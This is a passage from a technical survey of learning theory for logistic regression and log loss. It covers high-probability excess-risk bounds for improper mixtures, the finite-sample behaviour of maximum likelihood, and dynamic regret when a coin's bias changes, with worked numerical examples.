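where c is a positive constant. The mean therefore shrinks like 1/n while the deviations shrink only like 1/√n. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, notes that this holds for any learning rate η.

Two functions are enough to see how it can happen. Let one always predict 0 and the other always predict 1, and let the outcome be 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and 0 otherwise. The second function is better, and its risk is 1/2 − ε. If the progressive mixture rule predicts w, the average weight it gave to the second function, its excess risk is

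(1 − w)(2ε − w).

For w = 1/2 the excess risk is about −1/4, so the rule is far better than either function. The excess risk is positive only if w is below 2ε, meaning the worse function led for almost the entire run. In that case, with ε of order 1/√n, the excess risk is also of order 1/√n. For a million examples and ε = 0.0005, this happens on fewer than 1% of samples. Audibert's theorem likewise guarantees only that bad samples have some positive probability a for each n, not that half of all samples are bad.

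The theorem is for losses like squared loss on bounded outcomes, not logistic loss, and for a finite set of functions, not a ball of weight vectors. Van der Hoeven and colleagues nevertheless think progressive mixtures under log loss have the same weakness when the model is misspecified. They also cite a more severe failure in linear regression, shown by Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, an improper online version of least squares, has good regret, but on some distributions its excess risk after online-to-batch conversion stays above a constant with constant probability, however large the sample.

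Audibert also gave a remedy, the empirical star algorithm. It first finds the function in G with the smallest training loss, then minimises the training loss over all line segments that join this function to the other functions in G. For squared loss, its excess risk is of order ln|G|/n with high probability.

### The 2018 conversion and its error

When Foster and colleagues introduced the mixture for logistic regression, they also claimed a high-probability bound on excess risk. Their procedure modifies a standard technique called boosting the confidence, which Schapire introduced in 1990 and Mehta had refined for exp-concave losses. Mehta's version works for a proper learner whose mean excess risk is at most ψ:

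1. Split the data into K separate samples and train on each of them. By Markov's inequality, each resulting predictor has excess risk above e·ψ with probability at most 1/e.
2. Because the samples are independent, all K predictors are that bad with probability at most exp(−K).
3. Use fresh data to pick the predictor with the smallest loss.

Foster and colleagues used half of the data to train ln(2/δ) mixture predictors, rounded up, where δ is the allowed failure probability. For δ = 0.01, that is six predictors. They used the other half to learn six weights, one for each predictor, that add up to 1. Learning the weights is itself a proper learning problem, and a result of Mehta's applies to it, but that result only guarantees a risk close to that of the best of the six predictors.

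The first step is wrong because it applies Markov's inequality to the excess risk of an improper predictor, which can be negative. Mourtada and Gaïffas pointed out this mistake by Foster and colleagues in the conclusion of their paper on the SMP. Suppose that a predictor has excess risk −0.073 on 0.5% of samples and +0.00037 on the rest. Its mean excess risk is about zero, so a bound on the mean does not exclude this case, yet six independent copies are all bad with probability 0.995⁶ ≈ 0.97.

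Adding a constant to make the excess risk nonnegative does not help. If the excess risk is never below −0.073 and has a mean of at most 0.000007, Markov's inequality applied to the shifted quantity gives only a 98% upper bound on the probability that the excess risk exceeds 0.0013.

The error does not affect the regret bound or the expected excess risk of the mixture. It affects more than linear predictors, because Foster and colleagues stated the conversion for any online algorithm with log loss and also proposed using it for general function classes.

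### Playing against the midpoint

Five years later, van der Hoeven and colleagues gave a conversion that works for improper learners. They still averaged successive predictors but changed the losses the online algorithm runs on.

In round t, let qₜ be the probability that the learner gives to the observed label, and let pₜ be the probability that a weight vector θ gives to it. An ordinary mixture charges θ the loss −ln pₜ. The modified mixture charges it the loss at the midpoint,

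−ln( ½ pₜ + ½ qₜ ).

The mixture's prediction qₜ is the average of all the pₜ under the current weights, so the average of the midpoints is also qₜ. The telescoping argument for the ordinary mixture therefore still applies. It bounds the shifted regret, the learner's total loss minus the comparator's total midpoint loss. The bound is the same as before and depends on how much prior mass lies near good weight vectors.

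The midpoint is harder to compete with than the comparator alone. In the example above, suppose the learner predicts like the left end and the comparator is the right end. For both kinds of rare example, the midpoint's probability is at least half the higher of the two ends' probabilities. Its loss on a rare example is therefore about 5.5 nats lower than the learner's on average, and each rare example adds that difference to the shifted regret. To keep the shifted regret small, the learner has to hedge between the two ends.

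In each round, the ordinary mixture multiplies the weight of θ, relative to the average, by pₜ/qₜ, which can be close to zero. The modified mixture multiplies it by ½ + ½ pₜ/qₜ, so no weight vector loses more than half of its relative weight in one round.

### From the midpoint to a high-probability bound

The proof has three steps. The first is an inequality for the curvature of the loss. As a function of the probability p, the log loss −ln p is α-exp-concave with α = 1, whatever B is. (The factor exp(−B) of the proper learners came from treating the loss as a function of θ.) Suppose that the losses of the learner and the comparator differ by at most m, and let γ = 4 · max(m, 1/α). Then

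loss at the midpoint ≤ average of the two losses − (difference of the two losses)² / (4γ).

For example, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.204 and the losses differ by 2.197. With m = 2.197, the right side is 1.067, and the midpoint's loss is 0.693.

Now let rₜ be the learner's loss in round t minus the comparator's. Rearranging the inequality and adding up the rounds gives

Σ rₜ ≤ 2 · (shifted regret) − (1/(2γ)) Σ rₜ².

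The ordinary regret is at most twice the shifted regret, minus a term that grows whenever the learner and the comparator have different losses.

The last step moves from the observed losses to the risk. By convexity, the excess risk of the averaged predictor is at most 1/n times the sum of the conditional expectations of the rₜ. This sum differs from Σ rₜ by chance, typically by about √(Σ rₜ²). In the example above, the chance term is what makes the learner's choice of end unreliable. Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for sums in which each term has mean zero given the past, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the chance term is at most

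(1/(2γ)) · (sum of squares) + 2γ ln(1/δ).

The negative term from the second step cancels the sum of squares. What remains is

excess risk ≤ ( 2 · (shifted regret) + 2γ ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The same group had used a similar cancellation for strongly convex losses a year earlier, in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022). For K experts, squared loss and values between −1 and 1, their algorithm's regret is at most 32 ln K minus half the sum of squared differences between its predictions and the best expert's. Ordinary exponential weights has no such negative term. With two experts that always predict 0 and 1, there is a sequence on which its regret is between −12 ln n and 2 ln 2 for large n, while the sum of squared differences is at least n/2. The later version can handle log loss because it needs only bounded differences between losses,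 not bounded slopes.

### The guarantee for logistic regression

Log loss is unbounded, so m would be infinite without a further change. Van der Hoeven and colleagues mix the 50:50 forecast into each model's probability before computing the losses, with weight d/n, which is 0.00001 in the running setting. Every label then gets a probability of at least 0.000005, so any two losses differ by at most m = 12.2 nats. The mixing adds at most 2d/n to the excess risk.

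With a normal prior of standard deviation B/√d in each direction, they obtain the following for n ≥ 2d and any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of the averaged predictor against the best weight vector of length at most B is at most of order

( d ln(BR√n/d) + ln(n/d) · ln(1/δ) ) / n.

B appears only inside a logarithm, as in the mixture's regret bound, and d multiplies only the first term. The bound claimed in 2018 was weaker in one respect because it multiplied d ln(Bn) by ln(1/δ). The present bound adds the two, so lowering δ increases it by the same amount for every d.

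The explicit version that their proof yields is

( d (3 + ln(2 + B²R²n/(4d²))) + 8m ln(1/δ) ) / n.

For d = 10, B = 20 and a million examples, the first part is 168 nats and the second is 98 nats times ln(1/δ):

| Share of samples on which the bound holds | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00024 |
| 90% | 0.00039 |
| 99% | 0.00062 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0015 |

The 99% bound is about eight times the ordinary mixture's guarantee on mean excess risk. Most of that bound comes from the confidence term, which would remain even with a single parameter. In the two-parameter example, the same formula gives a bound of 0.00055, so this learner's excess risk can reach the random-round mixture's 0.0013 on at most 1% of samples.

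The first term still contains a factor of ln n, as in every bound that starts from regret over all rounds. For a related problem, van der Hoeven and colleagues remove it by using the first half of the data only to build a prior and running the modified mixture on the second half. When the learner has to estimate the probabilities of d possible outcomes from more than 4d independent draws, this gives an excess risk of at most

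(22d + 28 ln n · ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The logarithm now multiplies only the confidence term. They do not carry this out for logistic regression.

Vijaykumar's earlier high-probability bound for logistic regression has order d ln n · (ln(Bn) + ln(1/δ)) / n, but van der Hoeven and colleagues doubt that the algorithm behind it can run in polynomial time. Their own algorithm can run in polynomial time if it uses a uniform prior instead of a normal one and draws from the posterior with the slow sampler of Foster and colleagues. Van der Hoeven and colleagues also say that none of the faster improper methods for logistic regression, including the SMP, had a high-probability guarantee when they wrote.

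### Proper learners

Proper learners do not need the midpoint. Mehta proved that, for bounded exp-concave losses over a convex class, a regret bound for any online learner that stays in the class becomes a high-probability bound on the excess risk of its average. The argument also uses Freedman's inequality, but it controls the chance term differently. For any member f of the class and the best member f⋆,

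mean of (loss of f − loss of f⋆)² ≤ 4(1/α + m) · (excess risk of f).

A member of the class that is nearly as good as f⋆ must therefore have nearly the same loss as f⋆ on most examples, and the fluctuations shrink along with the excess risk. An improper predictor can badly violate the inequality. If it does much better than f⋆ on some examples and much worse on others, its excess risk can be zero, and then the right side is zero while the left side is large.

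For logistic loss, Mehta uses the exp-concavity constant exp(−B)/4, which makes 4(1/α + m) about 8 billion for B = 20. This large factor is partly real, as the two ends of the segment in the tilted example show. Their losses differ by 12.3 nats on every rare example, so the mean squared difference is 3.0, about 2,300 times the wrong end's excess risk of 0.0013. Online Newton Step thus gets a high-probability version of its guarantee of order d·exp(B)·ln n / n, which still includes the exponential factor.

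Mehta also removes the ln n by boosting. A learner that minimises the training loss over the class has expected excess risk of order d/n for fixed B. Training on several separate samples and using fresh data to choose between the results gives excess risk of order d ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Markov's inequality is valid here because every predictor belongs to the class.

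## Maximum likelihood on random features: small excess risk without a regret bound

Most people who fit a logistic regression compute the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), not a mixture or the SMP, and often put no limit on the length of the weight vector. The MLE is a proper learner, so the worst-case lower bounds for proper learners apply to it, and a sequential learner that predicts with it in every round has no finite regret bound. But if the features are independent draws from a distribution similar to a normal one, the excess risk of the MLE is of order d/n on nearly every sample.

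### The coin: two opposite failures

On a coin, the MLE k/n gives a side that it has not seen probability 0, which corresponds to an infinite weight.

Suppose follow-the-leader, the sequential version of maximum likelihood, predicts 1/2 on the first toss. It then gives probability 1 to the side that came up first, so its loss is infinite when the other side appears. Its total loss is therefore infinite on every sequence that contains both heads and tails.

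For a coin that can land either way, the MLE after n tosses has infinite excess risk if all the tosses agree and finite excess risk otherwise. With a fair coin and n = 1,000, the tosses all agree with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁹, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹, which is enough to make the expected excess risk infinite. On typical samples, though, the excess risk is close to 2(k/n − 1/2)², where k is the number of heads. This quantity averages 1/(2n) = 0.0005 and is below 0.0033 on 99% of samples.

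Limiting |θ| to 20 makes the expected excess risk finite, and for a fair coin it is then 0.0005 nats. The limit helps less when one side is rare. If tails has probability 0.001, 37% of samples of 1,000 tosses contain no tails. On those samples, the limited MLE gives tails a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and its excess risk is 0.012 nats, 24 times 1/(2n).

Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, study K possible outcomes and an allowed failure probability δ. If every outcome has probability at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n, the excess risk of the MLE is of order (K + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 coin tosses and δ = 0.01, the condition requires each side to have probability at least 0.17. If one side has positive probability below 0.0046, more than 1% of samples miss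 it. The MLE then gives that side probability zero and has infinite excess risk, so no finite 99% guarantee is possible. The statistician cannot check the condition, because it depends on the unknown probabilities.

### Repairing follow-the-leader

Grünwald and de Rooij avoid infinite losses by adding fake outcomes before the first real one. With one fake head and one fake tail, follow-the-leader for coin flips becomes the add-one rule, whose regret is at most ln(n + 1) on every sequence of n flips.

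This repair works well for a coin because every distribution of a toss belongs to the class. Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij recall in *Following the Flattened Leader* that, under misspecification, the expected regret for a model with one parameter is about ½ c ln n, where c is the true variance divided by the variance under the best model. If the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and the true variance is 100, the regret is about 345 nats for n = 1,000, compared with 3.5 for a Bayesian mixture. Any other learner that predicts with a member of the class has the same problem.

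They fix this by moving the prediction slightly outside the class. They multiply the predicted density by a factor that increases with the squared distance from the mean, which flattens the distribution slightly. For d parameters and bounded outcomes, the regret is then (d/2) ln n plus a constant, as long as the averages stay away from the extremes. *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation* (2011) reaches a bound of the same order by fitting the model with each possible next outcome included and then normalising, which is the SMP's formula applied in every round. Both results are for outcomes without feature vectors.

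### When logistic regression has an MLE

With features, a linearly separable sample is the counterpart of a sample that contains only heads, and the loss has no finite minimiser on it. If the feature vectors span all d dimensions, the MLE exists if and only if no nonzero θ satisfies yᵢ⟨θ,xᵢ⟩ ≥ 0 on every example. The MLE therefore doesn't exist even when the separating hyperplane passes through some of the examples.

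If the labels are fair coin flips, all 2ⁿ label sequences are equally likely, so the probability that the data are separable is the number of separable sequences divided by 2ⁿ. If any d of the feature vectors are linearly independent, that number equals the region count used in the lower bound on regret with known features. With ten parameters, the probability is exactly 1/2 at n = 20 and 0.05% at n = 40. Labels that follow a logistic model with a long θ⋆ are separable more often, because one hyperplane already classifies most of them correctly.

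Candès and Sur found a sharp threshold for normally distributed features in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018). As d and n grow with d/n fixed, the probability that the MLE exists tends to 0 or 1, depending on that ratio and the signal strength. According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), correlations between the features affect the threshold only through the signal strength. Because the signal strength is fixed in this limit, the result would not show, for example, that n has to grow exponentially with the length of θ⋆.

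The classical theory keeps the whole distribution fixed while n grows. In a well-specified model, it gives both the mean of the excess risk, d/(2n), and its spread. For d = 10 and a million examples, the mean is 0.000005, and the excess risk is below 0.000012 on 99% of samples. But the theory doesn't give the sample size needed for these figures to be accurate.

### Gaussian features and a true logistic model

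Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, answer this question for Gaussian features, meaning that the d features are independent standard normal variables. In their results, B is the length of the true weight vector θ⋆, or e ≈ 2.72 if θ⋆ is shorter. It is not a limit that the learner imposes. If the labels follow the logistic model and

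n ≥ c₁B(d + t),

then with probability at least 1 − exp(−t) the MLE exists and

L(θ̂) − L⋆ ≤ c₂(d + t)/n.

The theorem does not specify the universal constants c₁ and c₂. The condition is also necessary up to a constant factor. If d ≥ 70, t ≥ 1 and n ≤ c₃B(d + t), the sample is separable with probability at least exp(−t). For B = 20, d = 10 and 99% confidence, B(d + t) is about 290 examples.

So B affects only the sample size needed. Once n is large enough for the MLE to exist with high probability, its excess risk has the same order as in the classical limit. For a given n, the guarantee no longer holds if the norm of θ⋆ exceeds about n/d. Qian and colleagues' improper learner for Gaussian features has no such restriction.

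A sample can be separable even when θ⋆ does not separate it. For B = 20, about 2.8% of the labels fall on the wrong side of the true boundary. With d = 100 and n = 150, θ⋆ classifies every example correctly in only about 1.5% of samples, but some other weight vector does so in more than 99.99% of them. Chardon and colleagues prove that if n is much smaller than Bd, the probability that the MLE exists shrinks exponentially in √d or faster. Their constant is loose, however. The theorem requires n to be at most Bd/200, so for B below 200 it covers only samples with fewer examples than parameters, which are always separable.

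### Why B does not enter the excess risk

An example is informative about θ⋆ only if its log-odds are moderate. With Gaussian features and B = 20, only 4% of examples have log-odds between −1 and 1, and this share shrinks like 1/B. On these examples, the features perpendicular to θ⋆ have ordinary size, so the risk has curvature of order 1/B in those directions (0.020 for B = 20). The component along θ⋆ is at most 1/B in size there, so the curvature along θ⋆ is only of order 1/B³ (0.00016 for B = 20).

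The data therefore determine the direction of θ⋆ much better than its length. With ten parameters and a million examples, the fitted length has a standard error of 0.08, while the fitted direction is off by about 0.06 degrees. But an error in length raises the risk much less than an equally large error perpendicular to θ⋆. In a correct model the two effects cancel, because p(1 − p) is both the variance of the label and the second derivative of the loss in the log-odds. Each of the ten directions in parameter space contributes 1/(2n) to the expected excess risk, whatever the curvature along it.

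Small excess risk thus does not mean that every aspect of θ̂ is accurate. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the error of the MLE's length is at most of order

√(B³/n) + B²d/n.

No estimator can avoid the first term, even one that is given the direction of θ⋆. The second term appears to be an upward bias of the MLE, which makes its predictions overconfident. They conjecture that the bias is real in finite samples, and simulations and a theorem about the limit where d/n is fixed support this. They also construct an estimator that removes the bias. With 1,000 parameters, a million examples and B = 20, their formula predicts that the fitted length is too large by 0.16, twice the standard error. The bias contributes only 0.000002 of the total excess risk of about 0.0005.

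### When the labels do not follow a logistic model

If the model is misspecified, θ⋆ is the weight vector with the lowest risk and B its length. Chardon and colleagues then replace d + t by d + Bt. The MLE exists with probability at least 1 − exp(−t) once n is of order B(d + Bt), and its excess risk is of order

(d + Bt)/n,

both up to a factor of ln⁴B. The extra B multiplies only the confidence term, so it makes no difference to the order of the bound as long as Bt is at most of order d. They also give a distribution with Gaussian features on which the extra B is unavoidable.

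To see where the factor comes from, suppose the label is the sign of the first feature, flipped at random with probability 0.2%. The best weight vector θ⋆ then points along the first feature and has length 20. If the labels came from a logistic model with this θ⋆, the ones that disagree with the sign of the first feature would lie close to the boundary. Here the flipped labels can lie anywhere, often at points where θ⋆ gives the observed label log-odds of −10 or −20.

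A sample with no flipped labels is separable. With 1,000 examples, 13% of samples have no flipped labels, and lowering that probability to exp(−t) takes about 490t examples, or about 1.2B²t. This explains the additional B²t term in the condition for the maximum likelihood estimator to exist.

When some labels are flipped, the number of flips determines the length of the fitted vector. For a million examples, the standard error of the length is 0.28, compared with 0.08 in a correct model. With ten parameters, the trace of H⁻¹G, which replaces d in the formula for the mean, is about 17 here. Nearly 13 of that comes from the direction of θ⋆, whose contribution is proportional to B, while the other directions contribute no more than in a correct model. The expected excess risk is 0.0000086 instead of 0.000005, and the excess risk on the worst 1% of samples is above 0.00004 instead of 0.000012.

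### Which features behave like Gaussian ones

Light-tailed features alone do not ensure that the MLE is likely to exist, even in a large sample. Suppose that each feature is a random sign, +1 or −1, and that θ⋆ has a single nonzero weight, B. Every example then has log-odds of B or −B, and its label disagrees with the sign of the log-odds with probability at most exp(−B). Chardon and colleagues point out that the MLE exists with probability at most 10% unless n exceeds 0.1·exp(B). For B = 20, this threshold is 49 million, and with a million examples about 99.8% of samples are separable and so have no MLE.

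What Gaussian features have and random signs lack is a sufficient supply of informative examples near the boundary. Let u be the direction of θ⋆, and scale the features so that E[xxᵀ] is the identity matrix. Besides light tails, Chardon and colleagues assume two conditions with a constant c ≥ 1:

- *The margin condition.* For every s ≥ 1/B, at most a fraction cs of examples satisfies |⟨u,x⟩| ≤ s.
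- *The two-dimensional margin condition.* For every unit vector v with ⟨u,v⟩ ≥ 0, at least a fraction 1/(cB) of examples satisfies both |⟨u,x⟩| ≤ c/B and |⟨v,x⟩| ≥ max(1/B, ‖u − v‖)/c.

The margin condition is standard in the theory of classification. The two-dimensional version is new, and it requires examples near the boundary to vary in every other direction as well. Suppose the second feature is zero whenever the first lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and θ⋆ = (20, 0). Every example that carries information about the second weight then has log-odds of at least 10 in absolute value. The curvature in the second direction is at most 0.000045, compared with 0.020 for Gaussian features, so the second weight is much harder to estimate. Chardon and colleagues prove that, given the other two assumptions, the MLE can be as accurate as under Gaussian features, up to logarithmic factors, only if some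 version of this condition holds.

Every log-concave distribution, such as the normal or the uniform distribution on a convex set, satisfies all the conditions in every direction and for every B. When the features are independent random signs, the direction of θ⋆ matters. If all d weights are equal, the MLE behaves as it does with Gaussian features until B is of order √d. Beyond that, the required sample size again grows exponentially, like exp(B/√d). This result is mainly qualitative, because the constants in the proof require d to be at least about a million, and the constants in the risk bounds grow exponentially with c, which is 21,000 here.

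The table compares these guarantees with two earlier ones, as Chardon and colleagues report them. The numbers are for d = 10, B = 20 and 99% confidence (t = 4.6), and omit the unspecified constants.

| Features | Labels | Examples needed | Excess risk | Value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | logistic model | B(d + t) = 290 | (d + t)/n | 0.000015 |
| satisfying the conditions | logistic model | ln⁴B · B(d + t) = 24,000 | ln⁴B · (d + t)/n | 0.0012 |
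| satisfying the conditions | any | ln⁴B · B(d + Bt) = 160,000 | ln⁴B · (d + Bt)/n | 0.0082 |
| Gaussian (Ostrovskii and Bach) | any | ln⁴B · B⁸dt = 9 × 10¹³ | B³dt/n | sample too small |
| light-tailed (older general bound) | any | d·exp(B) = 5 × 10⁹ | d·exp(B)/n | sample too small |

The last row writes exp(B) for exp(cB), where c is an unknown constant. That bound assumes only light tails, so some exponential factor is necessary, as the random signs show. For Gaussian features, the bound does improve from B³ to a confidence term with a single B. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer had already obtained nearly the bound in the first row, with an extra factor of ln n, for the probit model, which is closely related to the logistic model.

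### Why the lower bound for proper learners does not apply

The lower bound for proper learners, which is of order √(B/n) until n is of order exp(B), comes from a three-point construction by Hazan and colleagues. That construction has none of the examples that the two-dimensional margin condition requires. Its common examples lie near the boundary but have no horizontal component. A few rare examples do have a horizontal component, but the best weight vector gives their labels log-odds of −12.7. The horizontal weight therefore depends on a few examples where the loss is almost linear.

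The construction satisfies the condition if c is large enough. After scaling the features, c must be at least 18 for B = 20, whereas c = 2 is enough for Gaussian features in the same direction. The required c grows in proportion to B because it must be at least the absolute value of the rare examples' log-odds. The constants in the risk bounds grow exponentially with c, so the bounds again contain a factor exponential in B, as the lower bound requires.

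The two kinds of result also scale features differently. The running setting limits feature vectors to length R = 1, but a standard Gaussian vector has length about √d, or 3.2 for ten features. Rescaling such vectors to length about 1 multiplies the weights by √d, so B = 20 with Gaussian features corresponds to about 63 in the running setting. General bounds with a factor exp(BR), such as the one for Online Newton Step, would then contain exp(63), about 2 × 10²⁷. Conversely, if the features in the running setting spread evenly in all ten directions, B = 20 there corresponds to about 6.3 with Gaussian features. For the three-point distribution, the weights have scaled length 2, so its difficulty does not come from a strong signal.

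### What a sequential learner would still pay

Follow-the-leader fails on independent Gaussian features as it does on coin flips. While the past examples are separable, lengthening a separating weight vector always reduces the loss on them, and in the limit the prediction for nearly every new example is 0 or 1. If the label then disagrees with the prediction, the loss is infinite. With B = 20 and ten parameters, this is almost certain to happen within the first few hundred rounds.

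A learner can avoid this by predicting 1/2 for the first 10Bd = 2,000 examples, for example, then switching to the MLE. The first phase has a total loss of 1,386 nats. If the classical formula d/(2t) is accurate after t = 2,000 examples, the remaining rounds up to a million add a cumulative excess risk of about 5·ln 500 ≈ 31 nats. But the total of about 1,400 nats applies only to typical runs on data of this kind. Against the halving adversary, whose examples are always separable, the learner's loss becomes infinite as soon as it switches to the MLE.

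## A coin whose bias changes halfway: what neither measure promises

In every case so far, one fixed parameter was a sensible standard for the whole data set. When the source of the data changes, a regret bound still holds but may compare the learner with a poor predictor, and an excess-risk bound does not cover examples from the new source. A coin whose bias changes after 500 tosses shows both effects.

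### Small regret against a bad comparator

Suppose that 450 of the first 500 tosses are heads and 50 of the last 500 are. The sequence has 500 heads in total, and the add-one rule's loss depends only on that total, so its regret is 3.23 nats, the same as for a typical run of a fair coin. Here are the losses in nats:

| Predictor | Tosses 1–500 | Tosses 501–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one rule | 165.9 | 530.4 | 696.4 |
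| Best fixed bias, 0.5 | 346.6 | 346.6 | 693.1 |
| Bias 0.9, then 0.1 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 325.1 |

The best fixed bias does no better than a predictor that ignores the data and always predicts 0.5. The add-one rule's total loss is nearly the same, but only because its low loss in the first half offsets its high loss in the second. At toss 501, when tails start coming up nine times out of ten, the rule still gives tails a probability of about 0.1, so its loss on a tail is 2.3 nats. Over the second half it loses 1.06 nats per toss, more than the 0.69 it would lose by always predicting 0.5.

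As the sequence gets longer, with the bias still changing halfway, the learner's regret per toss against the best fixed bias shrinks to zero, but its loss per toss remains about 0.37 nats higher than that of the predictor that uses the true bias in each half.

### Excess risk after the change

We now train the add-one rule on the first 500 tosses and use the result as a fixed predictor. If these are independent tosses of a coin with bias 0.9, the expected excess risk on another toss of that coin is about 0.001 nats, within the 0.002 guaranteed in the coin section. On this sample the rule gives heads a probability of 451/502 = 0.898, very close to the true 0.9.

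On a toss of the second coin, the same predictor has an expected loss of 2.07 nats, while the best achievable expected loss is 0.325. Over the second half, it would lose about 1,034 nats, nearly twice as much as the rule that keeps learning. The excess-risk guarantee is still true, but it applies only to the first coin.

Much smaller changes in bias matter too. If the bias moves from 0.9 to 0.9 − δ, a predictor that stays at 0.9 has an excess risk of about 5.6δ². This excess risk reaches 0.001 at δ = 0.013, which is also the standard error of a bias estimated from 500 tosses. A larger change therefore causes more excess risk than the estimation uncertainty that the guarantee accounts for.

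### The next toss

After all 1,000 tosses, the add-one rule predicts heads with probability 0.5. Whether this is a good forecast for toss 1,001 depends on how the sequence arose:

- If each toss used one of the two coins, picked at random, then the tosses were independent with an overall bias of 0.5. No forecast that lacks the identity of the next coin can do better than 0.693 nats.
- If the bias changed once and will stay at 0.1, the forecast loses 0.693 nats on average where 0.325 is possible.

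The regret is 3.23 nats in both cases because it depends only on the sequence, not on the process that generated it. To get a guarantee about the next toss, online-to-batch conversion assumes that the tosses are independent draws from one distribution. The swapping argument behind leave-one-out regret needs a slightly weaker assumption, that every order of the tosses, including the next one, is equally likely. A bias that changes halfway violates both assumptions. The add-one rule's leave-one-out regret on this sequence is 0.0010 nats, as it is for any 1,000 tosses.

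Neither measure limits the comparator's loss. With a regret of 3.23 nats, the total loss can be anywhere from about 3 to 696 nats, depending on how well the best fixed bias fits the flips.

### Dynamic regret and path length

Dynamic regret replaces the fixed comparator with a sequence of weight vectors u₁, …, uₙ:

Σₜ −ln qₜ(yₜ | xₜ) − Σₜ ln(1 + exp(−yₜ⟨uₜ,xₜ⟩)).

Ordinary regret is the special case of dynamic regret in which all the uₜ are equal, so Orabona calls dynamic regret guarantees strictly stronger. On the changing coin, the add-one rule's dynamic regret against the two true biases is 371 nats.

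No learner can keep dynamic regret small against every comparator sequence, as *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) points out. For 1,000 fair tosses, a comparator that jumps between θ = 20 and θ = −20 to match each label loses almost nothing, while any learner expects to lose at least 693 nats. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore grow with some measure of how much the comparator changes. The usual one is the path length, which Zinkevich introduced in 2003:

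P = Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, summed over t from 2 to n.

The jumping comparator has a path length of about 20,000. For the changing coin, the weight moves once, from ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to −2.20, so the path length P is 4.39.

A dynamic regret bound still covers only the rounds that have happened. It ensures that the learner kept up with past changes, but another change at toss 1,001 can make the forecast for that toss as bad as the one for toss 501.

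### One abrupt change

When the comparator changes only a few times, the number of changes can be a better measure of difficulty than the path length. *Switching regret* compares the learner with the best sequence that changes at most a fixed number of times.

If the learner knew when the coin changed, it could restart the add-one rule after toss 500. Its total loss would be 331.9 nats, which is 6.8 more than the loss from predicting the true bias in each half. A learner that does not know when the coin changed can use an equal-weight mixture of 1,000 experts. One expert never restarts, and each of the other 999 restarts after a different toss from 1 to 999. The mixture loses at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats more than the best expert, so its dynamic regret is at most 6.8 + 6.9 = 13.7 nats.

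Averaging over all divisions into any number of segments takes time quadratic in n. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) reduces this to about log n steps per toss by allowing only segments that come from repeated halving. The method's regret is at most one bit for each node in the tree of halvings, plus the regret from learning a new bias in each segment. For 1,000 tosses the tree covers 1,024 positions, and its first cut falls after toss 512. A cut after toss 500 takes eight successive halvings, which produce nine segments and 17 nodes. With the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule in each segment, the dynamic regret is at most 34 nats. If the coin had changed after toss 512, two segments would be enough and the bound would be 9.7 nats. *The Exhaustive Peres Transform* (2026) uses the method as a benchmark for a new code on strings that alternate between biases of 0.1 and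 0.9, and finds no compression advantage for the new code.

### Slow drift

A comparator that moves a little in every round changes n times, so a bound that adds a penalty for each change is useless. One can approximate it with a piecewise-constant comparator that jumps only when it has fallen a distance ε behind. If the original comparator moves a total distance P, the approximation needs at most P/ε jumps, but it can be off by ε in every round, always in a direction that increases the regret. If each jump adds about d nats, the total is of order dP/ε + nε, and the best ε gives √(dnP).

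Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, improve on this with a random staircase. When the comparator moves a small distance Δ, the staircase usually stays where it is, but with probability Δ/ε it jumps to a point at distance ε from the comparator's old position, in the direction of the move. Its average position is then exactly the comparator's position. To first order the errors in the loss cancel on average, and only a second-order error of about ε² per round remains. The total is now of order dP/ε + nε², and the best ε gives

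d^(2/3) n^(1/3) P^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors. The staircase appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to generate it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, lower the factor d^(2/3) to d^(1/3) with a proper learner. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no learner can do better over the whole class of exp-concave losses once n is at least of order d². Their lower bound uses squared losses that each depend on one coordinate. In every block of rounds, the comparator has a new random sign in each coordinate, and the learner sees too few examples per coordinate to estimate the signs before they change.

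These rates treat the exp-concavity constant as fixed. For logistic loss that constant is exp(−B), and the bound by Li and colleagues contains a term of order d·exp(B). At B = 20 that term is about 10¹⁰ nats, so the guarantee is uninformative in the running setting, as the Online Newton Step guarantee was for a fixed comparator.

### The 2026 bound for online logistic regression

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, avoid the exponential factor by modifying AIOLI, the improper learner from Jézéquel and colleagues. The original weights all past examples equally, which is a disadvantage after a change. The modified version multiplies the quadratic for an example from k rounds ago by βᵏ, where β is a discount factor below 1. It keeps the two virtual labels for the new example.

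The choice of β involves a trade-off. The learner effectively remembers only about 1/(1 − β) examples, so it never finishes learning, and this costs about (1 − β)·d(1 + B) nats in every round. On the other hand, after the comparator moves, old examples mislead the learner for about 1/(1 − β) rounds, which costs about P/(1 − β) in total. Balancing the two gives a bound of order

dB ln(Bn) + √(dBnP).

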